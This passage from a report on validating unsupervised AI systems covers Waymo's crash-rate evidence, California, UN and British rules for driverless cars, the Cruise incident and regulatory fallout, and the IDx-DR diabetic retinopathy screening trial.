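|---|---|---|---|
| A rate no higher than human drivers', if no failures occur | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| The rate to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| A rate 20% lower than human drivers' | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

They considered even these figures optimistic because they had treated the death rate for human drivers as fixed and exactly known. That rate had fallen from 1.73 deaths per 100 million miles in 1994 to 1.09 in 2013.

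Even a long record from a supervised test fleet is limited evidence, because it reflects both the cars and their operators, and because the developer keeps changing the software. Direct evidence of how the finished system drives alone can only come from letting it drive alone, so a developer that required this evidence before removing the driver could never remove the driver. Kalra and Paddock concluded that companies needed other methods, such as simulation and tests of particular scenarios, followed by pilot projects, and that some uncertainty would remain even then.

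### What Waymo relied on instead

Around the time it opened the Phoenix service, Waymo published *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (2020), which covers 6.1 million miles with trained operators. Even if nobody had died in those miles, the rule of three would have shown only that the death rate was below about 49 per 100 million miles, which is 45 times the human rate. Waymo acknowledged this kind of limit and considered the distance sufficient to detect moderate to large differences in the least severe collisions, which are much more frequent than the most severe ones.

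Waymo used simulation to estimate which collisions would have happened if the operators hadn't taken over, and added these to the real ones. This partly corrects for the operators' help. In the combined record, the Waymo car ran into the back of another vehicle only once, in a simulation where the other driver cut in and braked immediately. The method's accuracy depends on how well the simulation predicts what other people would have done, since they might have swerved or braked if the operator had not acted.

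Waymo's engineers also reconstructed fatal crashes between human drivers in Chandler, Arizona, and put their software in place of one of the drivers. Waymo reports on its *Safety Impact* page that the software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who initiated the crash, and 82% when it replaced the driver who had to respond. The second test is more demanding, because replacing a drunk or speeding driver with a car that obeys the speed limit removes the cause of many crashes.

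Waymo also compares its system with NIEON ("non-impaired with eyes on the conflict"), a model of a human driver who is sober and already looking at the danger when it arises. This is a higher standard than the average driver, since real people are sometimes drunk or looking at their phones. Waymo can use it only in simulations, because nobody knows how many miles people drive in that state.

*Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (2020) describes a review before every major change, including new software, a new type of vehicle, a larger operating domain and the removal of the operator. Reviewers consider the results of all the methods together, rather than relying on any one of them, and ask whether the change would create an unreasonable risk. If they find a critical problem, Waymo deals with it before going ahead.

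Waymo later organized this reasoning into a safety case, the structured argument described earlier. The safety case divides hazards among the vehicle's design, its driving behavior and the way Waymo runs the service, and sets criteria for each. A separate credibility assessment examines whether the argument is reasonable and the evidence trustworthy. *Expanding the Classical V-Model for the Development of Complex Systems Incorporating AI* (2025) describes this approach as treating safety first as a property that emerges from the design, then as an acceptable prediction before release, and finally as confidence that grows with use.

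The prediction still rests on the professional judgment of people who work for the company that wants to launch. Outsiders can read how Waymo decides, but they can't recalculate the decision as they can a crash rate. Gradual release limited the damage that a bad judgment could do. Waymo didn't report its first million miles without a human driver until February 2023, more than two years after opening to the public. Human driving results in about 0.01 deaths per million miles, so even a system ten times as deadly would probably not have killed anyone before Waymo could notice its more frequent, minor crashes.

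### Crash rates once the driver had gone

In that first million miles, Waymo (2023) counted two collisions serious enough to report to the police. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Data to Human Benchmarks* (Kusano et al., 2023) extended the analysis to 7.1 million miles. Waymo's cars were in 80% fewer crashes with a reported injury and 55% fewer crashes reported to the police than human-driven cars would have been over the same distance.

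*Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025) is the largest of the peer-reviewed crash-rate studies, covering 56.7 million miles up to January 2025. Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues took Waymo's crashes from the reports that driverless car companies must file with NHTSA, and calculated the human rates from police records and mileage data for the same areas. Counting crashes regardless of fault, they found that Waymo had significantly lower rates of crashes in which anyone reported an injury, crashes in which an airbag went off, and crashes in which somebody was seriously hurt or killed.

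They also divided the crashes into 11 types. The largest total reduction was in collisions between vehicles at intersections, where Waymo had 96% fewer crashes with a reported injury (95% confidence interval 87% to 99%) and 91% fewer with an airbag deployment (76% to 98%). Waymo wasn't significantly worse than human drivers in any type.

Waymo has since applied the same methods to more miles of driving and published the results on its website, without a new peer review each time. The table gives its results for 170.7 million miles up to December 2025. The counts follow from Waymo's published rates. The intervals are this report's own calculations and assume, for simplicity, that the human rates are known exactly.

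| Crashes with | Expected of human drivers | Waymo | Reduction | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A serious injury or death | 38 | 3 | 92% | 77% to 98% |
| An airbag deployment in any vehicle | 278 | 48 | 83% | 77% to 87% |
| Any reported injury | 666 | 122 | 82% | 78% to 85% |

The improvement varies widely by type of crash. At intersections, human drivers would have had 262 crashes with a reported injury, and Waymo had 10. For rear-end crashes, the figures were 102 and 57. Many of those 57 were presumably other drivers hitting a Waymo, which better software can do less to prevent.

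By June 2026 the total had passed 270 million miles, and Waymo reported 95% fewer crashes with serious or fatal injuries and 82% fewer with any injury than human drivers. Comparison with the December figures suggests that the injury rate over the latest 100 million miles was also a little over 80% below the human rate. Waymo had therefore kept its safety advantage while growing quickly, although the newer data include a fifth metropolitan area, Atlanta.

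### Deaths and other outcomes too rare to judge

Waymo doesn't report deaths separately because it hasn't driven far enough for a meaningful comparison. At RAND's national rate, human drivers would cause about three deaths in 270 million miles, so even a record with no deaths would fall just short of showing that Waymo was no worse. If Waymo's cars cut deaths by 80%, they would need to drive about 580 million miles to have a good chance of proving it. At the rate of more than 4 million miles a week that Waymo reported in its 170-million-mile update, it would cover the remaining distance in about a year and a half.

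Some results for individual cities are also based on too few crashes. Waymo's table shows a 100% reduction in serious-injury crashes in Austin, but human drivers would have had only about two there over the same distance, and would have had none about 15% of the time. In total, Waymo had six head-on crashes with an airbag deployment, compared with an expected seven for human drivers, which is no evidence of a difference.

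Waymo pools data from all its software versions and vehicles to get enough miles for its comparisons. It notes that most of the miles are recent and that researchers evaluate other safety technology the same way. Pooling is reasonable for judging the service as a whole, but it gives less assurance about a new model such as the Zeekr Ojai, because a problem in a small number of new cars could easily go unnoticed in the average.

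### Is the average human driver the right comparison?

The average for human drivers includes drunk drivers, teenagers and people in old cars with few safety features, so a system could beat it and still drive worse than a careful person. Waymo replies that comparing its cars with the average shows what happens when they replace today's traffic, and that nobody has the mileage data to calculate a local crash rate for sober, attentive drivers.

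For a harder test, researchers at the reinsurer Swiss Re worked with Waymo to compare its insurance claims over 25.3 million miles with those for recent human-driven cars, from model years 2018 to 2021. According to *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026), Waymo had 86% fewer claims for property damage and 90% fewer for injuries. The reductions were 88% and 92% against all human-driven cars, so the age of the cars explains very little of the difference. Some drivers of newer cars are careless, so these figures don't measure how Waymo compares with careful drivers.

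Professional drivers are another possible baseline. Chen and Shladover (2024), in *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems*, found that Waymo crashed less often per mile in San Francisco than Uber drivers did, while Cruise, a rival company, crashed far more often. Waymo had driven only about a million driverless miles in the city's pilot, too few to learn much about serious crashes, but the contrast with Cruise shows that removing the driver doesn't automatically make driving safe.

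The human rate also depends on whether the analyst counts crashes or crashed vehicles. If two cars each drive 100 miles and then hit each other, there has been one crash in 200 miles, but one crashed vehicle for every 100 miles driven. Waymo counts each of its cars that crashes, so it uses the crashed-vehicle rate for human drivers too. The national figures are 1.9 crashes and 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles. Jacobs compared Tesla's record with the human crash rate, about 2 per million miles. Tesla's 12 driverless crashes per million miles, which include minor scrapes, are six times that rate but nearly four times the human crashed-vehicle rate.

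Waymo raises the injury crash rate for human drivers to account for the estimated 32% of injury crashes that people don't report. Without this adjustment, the reduction in injury crashes falls from 82% to about 73%, so the conclusion that Waymo's cars have fewer injury crashes than human drivers doesn't depend on this uncertain estimate. Waymo doesn't make this adjustment for crashes involving airbag deployment or serious injuries.

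### Easier roads and empty cars

Quartz (2026) reported analysts' complaint that Waymo's cars drive only on urban roads the company has mapped in advance. Waymo's comparison accounts for much of this by using human crashes on surface streets in the same counties, leaving out freeways, and giving more weight to the parts of each city where its taxis drive most. Location matters a lot, since human drivers have 7.47 injury crashes per million miles on the San Francisco streets in the comparison and only 1.98 on those in Phoenix.

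The adjustment doesn't account for time of day, although driving late at night is more dangerous. If Waymo's taxis do a larger share of their driving at night than other cars do, the comparison is biased against Waymo. The cities in the data get little or no snow, and Waymo had driven too little on freeways to compare crash rates there. The results are therefore stronger evidence about the streets Waymo has served than about Denver, where it opened to the public in September 2026.

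Nearly half of Waymo's miles in California carry no passenger, according to *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026). Some of the reduction in injury crashes could therefore come from cars that had no passengers to injure. Waymo answers that it counts injuries to pedestrians and people in other vehicles, and that airbags deploy whether or not anyone is inside. Crashes with an airbag deployment fell by 83%, about as much as injury crashes, so empty cars can't explain most of the improvement.

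Empty miles expose other people to extra traffic. If half of Waymo's miles everywhere carried no passenger, it would have about 1.4 injury crashes per million miles with a passenger, well below the human rate of 3.9. This is a strict test, because human taxi drivers also drive without passengers.

### Waymo's part in the research

Waymo's own researchers produced the main crash studies, and the company supplies the mileage. This weakness is less serious because others can check the rest. The crash reports go to a federal regulator that can investigate gaps, the data on human drivers come from public records, and anyone can download Waymo's files and repeat the calculations. Peer reviewers examined the methods, though peer review doesn't include auditing the mileage.

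*Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) offers a check that doesn't require mileage data from Waymo. It compares the mix of crash types in federal reports for all driverless operators with the mix for human drivers. If a system is especially good at avoiding intersection crashes, they should make up a smaller share of its crashes than of human drivers' crashes. The mix is consistent with the pattern in Waymo's studies, but it can't show whether driverless cars crash less often overall.

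### Remote assistance

Waymo's remote assistants give its cars more information about unusual situations but don't drive them, and an outside auditor found that this assistance followed the industry's best practices. Waymo's crash studies cover trips that no human drove, either in the car or remotely. These trips count as unsupervised operation under the definitions used so far. Tesla's remote operators, by contrast, have sometimes taken control of the car.

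Even so, the cars achieved their low crash rate with human help. Waymo says remote assistance is part of why it has been able to expand safely. Its crash data don't include how often the cars request help, how long they wait for an answer or how often the answer is wrong. Without those figures, outsiders can't estimate how many helpers a larger fleet would need, or what would happen if a network failure left many cars waiting at once.

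### School buses and blocked streets

A low crash rate can hide a specific fault. Liberal.gr reported in March 2026 that NHTSA and the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents, were looking into how Waymo's taxis behaved around school buses. A taxi that drives past a stopped school bus could hit a child stepping out, but it usually hits nobody and so adds nothing to the crash count.

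Waymo argues that its cars meet many difficult situations every week and couldn't have such a low crash rate if they handled them badly. This is persuasive for common dangers, such as a driver running a red light, but not for a rare situation, which the cars could mishandle every time without much effect on the overall crash rate. Finding such faults requires tests of that situation and records of traffic violations as well as crashes.

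San Francisco has a related complaint about stuck taxis, which police officers or firefighters sometimes have to deal with. Waymo's data include any crash in which another vehicle hits a stopped taxi, but they leave out crashes in which nothing touches the Waymo, to match the police records for human drivers. The comparison therefore misses a collision between two cars swerving around a stuck taxi. It also misses a fire engine arriving late because a taxi is in the way, since that isn't a crash.

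## How regulators check driverless cars: California's permits and the UN rules of 2026

Waymo decided for itself when its cars were safe enough to drive without an operator. Outsiders could check that decision against crash rates only after the cars had carried passengers for years. Kalra and Paddock showed that test mileage alone can't establish before launch whether cars are safe enough. But a regulator can ask for the developer's safety argument in advance, and in 2026 both California and a United Nations forum adopted rules for requesting it.

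### California's three permits

For years California relied heavily on companies' own assurances. Under rules from 2018, a manufacturer certified that it had tested its vehicle and was satisfied that it was safe for public roads, according to PropertyCasualty360's *California DMV approves driverless testing and public use rules for autonomous vehicles* (2018). The state's DMV overhauled those rules on 28 April 2026. Companies still have to certify many things, but the new rules also include minimum test distances, a safety case and stronger enforcement powers, according to the California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026).

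A company begins with a permit to test with a driver. The California DMV's *Article 3.7. Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* requires the company to first test the car in controlled conditions that resemble the intended operating domain, and to show that it can pay $5 million in damages. A test driver then sits behind the wheel, watches the road and takes over when necessary. The company may carry members of the public but may not charge them.

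To get the second permit, for driverless testing, a company must have driven 50,000 miles autonomously with a driver on board, on public roads throughout the operating domain. For trucks and other vehicles of 10,001 pounds or more, the requirement is 500,000 miles, of which up to 400,000 can be in other states. The company must also submit its crash reports and its records of system failures and hard braking from the previous year. It must certify that the system is Level 4 or 5 and that emergency services can reach its remote staff within 30 seconds.

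The third permit, for deployment, lets the company offer the cars to the public. It requires another 50,000 miles without a driver, or 500,000 for heavy vehicles, so the law firm Covington puts the total at 100,000 miles for a driverless car and a million for a driverless truck. The California DMV's *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) also requires the department to be satisfied that the system poses no "unreasonable risk of accident, death, injury, or exacerbating injury". Covington notes that the rules don't define an unreasonable risk. Robotaxi companies need separate permission from the state's Public Utilities Commission.

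The permits help outsiders judge a forecast, because the DMV publishes the names of the companies that hold each one. A company without a driverless testing permit can't be close to opening a driverless taxi service in California, whatever date its chief executive has named. The DMV has 30 business days to decide whether a deployment application is complete and another 30 to ask for corrections, and it must give 30 days' public notice before it approves a driverless service. The driving may take less time than this paperwork, since twenty cars that each cover 100 miles a day would finish 50,000 miles in 25 days.

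### What 50,000 miles can show

If a car completes its 50,000 miles without a crash, then by the rule of three its crash rate is below 3/50,000 per mile, or 60 per million miles, with 95% confidence. The national rate for human drivers is about 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles, so a car with this record could still be crashing 18 times as often as they do.

The table shows how likely a clean record would be at different true crash rates. It uses the human rate for all vehicles, although the rate for trucks alone would be different.

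| True crash rate | Chance of no crash in 50,000 miles | Chance of no crash in 500,000 miles |
|---|---|---|
| Same as human drivers (3.3 per million miles) | 85% | 19% |
| Three times as high | 61% | 0.7% |
| Ten times as high | 19% | Almost zero |

A car ten times as crash-prone as a human driver would therefore complete the test distance without a crash about one time in five. The 500,000-mile distance for trucks is much more informative, but a truck as good as a human driver would usually crash at least once over that distance. A company that has had crashes can still apply to the DMV if it reports them, and the test driver may have prevented other crashes in the first phase.

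For deaths the required distance is negligible. Kalra and Paddock's figure of 275 million miles is 5,500 times as long.

The miles are more useful for finding common faults. If a car makes a certain dangerous mistake once every 10,000 miles on average, it has a 99% chance of making it at least once in 50,000 miles, and the test driver may well notice. The requirement can keep a clearly unready car from driving alone, but it can't distinguish a car that is slightly better than a human driver from one that is several times worse, so the argument that a car is safe has to rest mostly on the safety case.

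### What the safety case contains

California's definition of a safety case is much the usual one, and the test is again "unreasonable risk". The evidence must cover five areas: what happens when components fail, whether the system operates safely when nothing is broken, risks specific to AI, cybersecurity, and how the company runs its fleet.

The DMV also lists 14 elements that the company must address or explain leaving out. For testing, the company may describe how it looks for both known dangerous situations and ones it hasn't yet thought of. For remote assistance, it must state what triggers a request, what the helper can see, and the average and maximum delay on the connection.

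The California DMV reads a "comprehensive description" of this argument and doesn't ask for all the evidence behind it. Its *Final Statement of Reasons* explains that the evidence may be highly technical and voluminous. The DMV also chose not to impose one technical standard, because no single standard covers the whole of automated driving. Instead, companies must explain which standards and methods they used. The DMV may consult outside experts but doesn't have to. According to Covington, the requirement goes further than UL 4600, an industry standard for such safety cases, and the DMV rejected companies' objections to its breadth.

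A capable reader of a company's description can find a missing hazard or a conclusion that doesn't follow, but will find it much harder to discover that a simulation is wrong. If a company reports that its software avoided 95% of simulated collisions, the DMV can ask how the company checked the simulator against real crashes, but it would need the underlying data and considerable expertise to judge the answer. The company's own judgment therefore still matters a great deal, as it did at Waymo, although a regulator now also reviews the description and can refuse approval.

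### When the operation changes

A permit covers a described operation, and seven kinds of change require a new application:

- a different automation level;
- a new type of road;
- an increase of more than 15 mph in the maximum speed;
- a new geographic area;
- different days or hours;
- the removal of a restriction, such as one on driving in fog;
- a new make or model of vehicle.

The company must update its safety case and drive another 25,000 test miles, or 250,000 for heavy vehicles. It can't rely on its San Francisco record alone in a city with different roads, which partly addresses the concern that test conditions don't match those of actual use.

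Software updates are not on the list, so an update that alters how every car brakes needs no new permit step, although starting the service an hour earlier in the morning does. Companies must tell the DMV which software version they are running when they apply, and the California DMV's *Initial Statement of Reasons* (2025) explains that this will help the department track risks by version. But requiring a new approval for each version would be impractical for a company that updates its cars every few weeks. The DMV therefore approves the company's methods for testing new software along with the car, and those methods have to keep working after it grants the permit.

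### Monthly reports and graded sanctions

California used to collect disengagement reports, which counted each time a test car left autonomous mode. Like other intervention rates, the results depended partly on when drivers chose to take over. A careful driver who took over early made the car look worse, and a company could improve its figures by telling drivers to wait. The DMV concluded that the reports gave no meaningful insight into safety and dropped them.

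Companies now report each month the system failures that made a test driver take over. They must include a failure even if a simulation suggests that the car would have avoided a crash. But they still decide which takeovers followed a failure, and a bad decision by software that was working as designed might not count as one. They also report miles driven, hard braking, and any driverless car that got stuck in a traffic lane until a person drove or towed it away. For each stuck car, they must tell the DMV how long it stood there and whether it blocked an emergency vehicle. These reports could help address San Francisco's complaint that crash statistics miss taxis blocking the street.

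Since July 2026, police officers have also been able to write a notice when they see a driverless car break a traffic law. The company must send the notice to the DMV within 72 hours, or within 24 hours if the officer marks it as urgent. These notices can reveal faults that rarely cause a collision, such as passing a stopped school bus, but only if an officer sees them.

If something goes wrong, the DMV can limit a company's fleet size, area, road types, hours or weather conditions. It can also order the company to put a test driver back in the car, which restores human oversight without ending the program. It normally gives 15 days' notice of a suspension during testing and 30 days' notice after deployment, but it can suspend immediately if there is an imminent hazard or if a company misrepresents safety information about its deployed cars. To get a restriction lifted, the company must show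 how it has dealt with the cause.

### Cruise under the earlier permits

Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors (GM), showed how the earlier system could fail. In 2021 the DMV allowed the company to run a commercial driverless service in parts of San Francisco at night, at up to 30 mph. In August 2023 the Public Utilities Commission let Cruise and Waymo charge for driverless rides across the city at all hours. About a week later a Cruise taxi collided with a fire truck, and Cruise agreed to the DMV's request to halve its fleet while the DMV investigated.

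On 2 October 2023 a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The car braked, hit her and stopped. Its software misclassified the impact as a side collision, and the car tried to pull over, dragging the woman about 20 feet at up to 7 mph. This made her injuries worse, although leaving the traffic lane is usually sensible after a fault, and California's deployment rules call for companies to describe how their cars will do it where practicable.

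Cruise met DMV officials the next day. According to the DMV's suspension order, the video the officials saw ended when the car first stopped, and they learned of the dragging from another government agency. Cruise maintained that it had shown the whole video. The law firm Quinn Emanuel, which Cruise hired to investigate, reported in January 2024 that Cruise staff had tried to play the full video to regulators, at times over a poor internet connection, but had not told them about the dragging. The firm blamed poor leadership and a hostile attitude to regulators, but did not find that employees had set out to deceive them.

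The DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October, saying that the cars were unsafe and that the company had misrepresented safety information. Two days later Cruise stopped driverless operation nationwide. It later paid $112,500 in a settlement with the Public Utilities Commission, $1.5 million to NHTSA over incomplete crash reports, and a $500,000 criminal fine for a false report. These payments were small compared with the more than $10 billion that GM had spent on Cruise. Losing the permits did far more damage, and GM stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024.

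The suspension also drew attention to how much help the cars had been getting. The New York Times reported in November 2023 that staff intervened to assist the cars every 2.5 to 5 miles. Cruise's chief executive, Kyle Vogt, put remote assistance at 2% to 4% of driving time in complex city traffic, and the company said its cars often requested help before it was clear they needed it. The service still counts as unsupervised because nobody had the job of watching each car continuously. But a passenger who saw an empty driver's seat could easily have underestimated how much the service depended on people.

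The 2026 rules fix some of these weaknesses. In August 2023 the DMV had to ask Cruise to shrink its fleet, but now it can order a company to do so. It can also demand information about an incident and suspend a company that doesn't answer. Two gaps remain. Every test car must carry a recorder that saves sensor data from the 30 seconds before a collision, but the dragging happened afterward, so the DMV would still have to request that footage. And although the DMV calls remote staff critical to safe operation, the monthly test reports don't include how often cars ask for help. At Cruise's reported rate, a car would make 10,000 to 20,000 requests in its 50,000 driverless miles, and the reports would include only those that ended with the car stranded.

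### The UN rules of June 2026

On 24 June 2026, the World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations, a UN body that writes common technical rules for cars, adopted its first rules for fully automated driving. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* notes that the rules came a decade after early predictions of widespread automated driving had failed to come true. The rules consist of a UN Regulation and a global technical regulation, which have largely the same requirements but differ in legal effect.

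Both require the manufacturer to have a safety management system, a set of procedures for finding and dealing with hazards from the first design until the last car leaves the road. An audit checks whether the company has these procedures and uses them. The manufacturer then tests the system in simulation, on tracks and on public roads, and must show that its test methods are credible. For a simulator, this means evidence that simulated cars and pedestrians behave enough like real ones for the results to be reliable.

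According to GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for a new UN Global Technical Regulation* (2026), the manufacturer brings this evidence together in a safety case for the whole driving task. The safety case must show that the system poses no unreasonable risk and drives at least as well as a competent human. After launch, the manufacturer must monitor its cars and report on their performance, so later data can contradict the prediction on which the approval was based.

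Draft guidance from May 2026, in GlobalAutoRegs' collection of working papers, outlines how an assessment might work. The assessor reads the safety case and chooses scenarios to confirm its claims, which may include conditions at or beyond the edge of the operating domain. If the system contributed to a collision during testing, the manufacturer has to find the root cause and show that the final version deals with it.

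The drafters didn't settle on a required number of tests. For tests of how a person responds to a request to take over, a proposal from the European Commission removed references to statistical methods for choosing a sample size and encouraged manufacturers to justify their choice. This lets manufacturers use good engineering judgment, but assessors may disagree about how much evidence is enough. The drafters also left remote assistance for later work, which is a significant omission after the Cruise case.

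### Who assesses the case, and from when

The UN Regulation works by type approval. Before a manufacturer can sell a type of vehicle under it, a government authority, usually with the help of a technical testing body, checks that the type meets the requirements. Other countries that apply the regulation then accept the approval, so the manufacturer doesn't have to start again in each one. At a drafting session in January 2026, Switzerland asked whether the requirements for an authority's competence also applied to countries that accept approvals from elsewhere, and Britain explained that they applied only to countries that grant approvals. A country that accepts an approval therefore relies on the competence of an authority it doesn't control.

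Under self-certification, which the United States uses, the manufacturer declares that its vehicle meets the standards, and the government can later test the vehicle, investigate it and order a recall. The global technical regulation suits both systems. Countries that vote for it agree to consider it under their own procedures, and it has no effect there until they write it into national law. The United States supported the rules and planned to publish the draft for public comment, but this doesn't mean that NHTSA will start approving driverless cars. China has based national rules on the draft and added more detailed requirements.

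UN News reported that the new framework would enter into force in about a month. That seems too early for the UN Regulation, because the treaty behind it gives countries six months to object after the UN notifies them. Early 2027 is more likely. Even then, each country's traffic law will determine whether a car may drive on its roads with nobody at the wheel.

### Britain's careful and competent driver

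Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 covers more of these questions in one law. It treats a vehicle as driving autonomously only if nobody is monitoring it or its surroundings in case they need to intervene immediately. This is close to what this report means by unsupervised operation. Ministers must publish safety principles designed to ensure that authorized vehicles are at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers".

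This standard is higher than matching the average driver, and harder to measure because nobody has separate mileage data for careful drivers. If careful drivers crashed half as often as the average, a developer would need twice as many clean miles to show by the rule of three that its cars were no worse. A company will probably have to argue scenario by scenario that its cars meet the standard, as Waymo does with its simulated attentive driver.

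Each authorized vehicle has a company responsible for how it drives. A person sitting in the car while it drives itself is largely immune from prosecution for driving offenses. The company commits a crime if it gives the regulator false safety information or withholds relevant information, and the penalties are heavier if someone then dies or is seriously injured. If Cruise had operated in Britain, it would have faced these provisions from the start.

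The Act also prohibits misleading marketing. Ministers can reserve certain descriptions for authorized vehicles, and nobody may promote a car in a way likely to make people think it can safely drive itself unwatched when it can't. California had to rely on more general rules to bring its case against Tesla over feature names. In June 2025 the British government announced that it would allow commercial pilot programs without a safety driver from spring 2026 and implement the full Act in the second half of 2027.

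### Texas and US federal law

Texas regulates driverless vehicles much more lightly. A 2017 law allowed them on its roads if they could obey traffic law, carried a data recorder and insurance, and met federal vehicle standards. It also barred cities from adding their own rules. A 2025 law requires commercial driverless operators to get state authorization, which they obtain largely by submitting their own written statements. The state sets no minimum test distance and reviews no safety case, but it can suspend or restrict an operator whose vehicles endanger the public.

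Texas's rules are closer to the American norm than California's. Carrier Atlas, a trucking trade site, describes California's approach as more prescriptive than that of at least 26 other states. Many California companies had to test their heavy trucks in states such as Texas because California had no procedure for allowing them.

Federal standards cover brakes, lights and crash protection, but not how well an automated system drives. States fill that gap in different ways. NHTSA requires crash reports and can order recalls. For nearly a decade it has also encouraged companies to publish safety self-assessments, which Covington describes as voluntary and mostly high-level narratives. NHTSA does not approve or comment on them.

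California's rules may not survive in their current form. Federal vehicle standards can override state ones, and Covington suggests that some of California's design requirements, such as a two-way voice link for emergency services, may encroach on NHTSA's authority. The California Teamsters, a union that represents truck drivers, have threatened to sue, and state and federal politicians have promised to overturn the rules.

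### Should approval come before deployment?

The main argument for requiring approval is that driverless cars endanger pedestrians and others who never agreed to take part. Passengers can at least choose another taxi. The developer also has a financial interest in launching and often a public forecast to meet, so someone without those interests should review its safety argument first. Under self-certification, regulators mostly learn of problems through crashes and complaints, so they usually act only after someone has been hurt or nearly hurt.

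But delaying a good system also hurts people. By Waymo's figures up to December 2025, its cars had about 3.2 fewer injury crashes per million miles than human drivers would have had. An approval process that held up 10 million miles of such driving would therefore lead to about 32 extra injury crashes. The public would not trace those crashes to the regulator but would blame it for approving an unsafe system like Cruise's, which gives officials a reason to be too cautious. An approval can also reassure the public too much when the regulator has read only a description of the evidence.

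A regulator that starts with a small fleet and gets prompt crash reports could spot a very bad system within a month or two, with much less harm than a citywide launch would cause. Suppose it allows 50 cars, each driving 100 miles a day. In a month they would cover about 150,000 miles. Cars as good as human drivers would average about half a crash in that time, and cars ten times worse would average five. California can approve cars gradually in this way because it has the power to cap a fleet, though it doesn't require every company to start small.

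Running a small fleet does not help find a rare fault like the one that made a Cruise car drag the pedestrian in San Francisco. Cruise's driverless cars had covered millions of miles before it appeared. An engineer or regulator would have had the best chance of finding it in advance by asking what the car would do after hitting someone, and testing the answer with a dummy under the wheels.

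## Diabetic eye screening: an AI diagnosis without a doctor's reading

California sets a test distance for driverless cars but no maximum crash rate. In medicine, the developer of an eye-screening system had to meet accuracy thresholds, agreed in advance, before clinics could use it without a specialist checking its answers.

IDx-DR, now called LumineticsCore, checks for diabetic retinopathy, damage to the blood vessels of the retina that can cause blindness. Treatment works best early, but fewer than half of people with diabetes keep to the recommended schedule of eye examinations. The system can be used in a family doctor's office, where an employee photographs each eye twice and sends the four images to the developer's server. One algorithm checks the quality of the images and can prompt the employee to retake them. Another looks for signs such as bleeding and fatty deposits and gives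 a single result for the patient, either more than mild retinopathy or not.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorized IDx-DR on 11 April 2018 for adults with diabetes and no earlier diagnosis of retinopathy. It was the first AI system in any field of medicine that the agency allowed to diagnose patients without a clinician also interpreting the image. The agency's decision summary, reproduced in Innolitics' *IDx-DR*, limits the system to one camera model and includes a warning that it doesn't detect glaucoma or other diseases.

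An employee takes the photographs, a physician reviews the system's result and advises the patient, and an eye specialist examines everyone the system flags. If the system can't give a result, the clinic must retest or refer the patient. The system still operates unsupervised, because nobody checks its diagnoses as it makes them. The specialist will discover a false alarm, but a patient whose disease the system missed goes home, and the mistake may stay hidden until the next screening.

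### The 2018 trial

In *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system*, Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues (2018) enrolled 900 people at ten primary care sites across the United States between January and July 2017. The staff who took the photographs had no eye imaging experience and received four hours of training.

The trial took its correct answers from the Wisconsin Fundus Photograph Reading Center, which had long graded retinopathy for major drug trials. Certified photographers took wider, stereoscopic images of the same patients with a different camera. Three experienced readers graded these images without seeing the software's answers, and the majority grade was used as the correct answer.

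The trial measured sensitivity (the share of patients with the disease whom the system flags) and specificity (the share of patients without the disease whom the system clears).

| Measure | Level the trial had to rule out | Target | Result | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 75% | 85% | 87.2% | 81.8% to 91.2% |
| Specificity | 77.5% | 82.5% | 90.7% | 88.3% to 92.7% |

The software flagged 173 of the 198 patients with more than mild retinopathy and cleared 556 of the 621 without it. The specificity in the table is slightly higher than these counts imply because it corrects for a change partway through the trial, when researchers began deliberately recruiting patients with poorly controlled diabetes.

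The paper says the system exceeded its 85% endpoint for sensitivity. The estimate was above 85%, but its confidence interval extends down to 81.8%, so the trial showed convincingly only that sensitivity was above 75%. With the same estimate, the trial would have needed nearly 900 patients with the disease to bring the bottom of the interval above 85%. Specificity comfortably exceeded its target.

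The system flagged all 16 patients with the most advanced form of retinopathy. This result is reassuring, but 16 patients are too few to rule out a miss rate as high as 17%.

Of the 892 people who completed the procedures, 73 do not appear in the main results. The reading center had no complete grading for 40 of them, and the software couldn't grade the images of the other 33. Ten of those 33 had more than mild retinopathy, so clinics need to follow the instruction to refer patients whose images the software can't grade. Abràmoff and colleagues recalculated sensitivity on the worst-case assumption that the software was wrong about all 40 people without a complete grading. Sensitivity fell to 80.7%, and the lower end of its confidence interval was 76.7%, still above the 75% that the trial had to rule out.

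In three earlier studies that used the same grading standard, ophthalmologists who examined the eye directly found 33%, 34% and 73% of cases. These results suggest that specialists miss many cases, but they don't prove that the software is better than a specialist, because the studies involved different patients.

### Why the pass mark came first

Screening software needs a cutoff for how suspicious an image must look before it flags the patient. A lower cutoff finds more disease but raises more false alarms. A developer that chose the cutoff after seeing the results could pick whichever one happened to work best on those patients. It could also change the definition of the disease or exclude a clinic with poor results.

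This trial allowed a 2.5% chance that a system that isn't good enough would pass by luck. If the developer could run ten independent analyses, each with that error rate, and report the best, the chance of at least one pass would be 1 − 0.975^10, or 22%. Fixing the measure and the threshold beforehand keeps that chance at 2.5%.

These precautions mattered because IDx, the developer, funded the trial. IDx froze the software and its cutoff before the first patient enrolled, and an outside company kept IDx away from the system and the results until the data were final. The system had to pass on both sensitivity and specificity, so IDx could not succeed by sacrificing one for the other. For example, a system that flagged every patient would have perfect sensitivity but zero specificity.

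### What the errors mean for 1,000 patients

Of the 500 trial patients whom the clinics had not recruited for poorly controlled diabetes, 97 (about a fifth) had more than mild retinopathy. The table applies the trial's sensitivity and specificity to 1,000 patients with usable photographs, at that rate of disease and at two lower rates.

| Patients with the disease | Found | Missed | False alarms | Share of flagged patients who have it |
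|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 174 | 26 | 74 | 70% |
| 100 | 87 | 13 | 84 | 51% |
| 50 | 44 | 6 | 88 | 33% |

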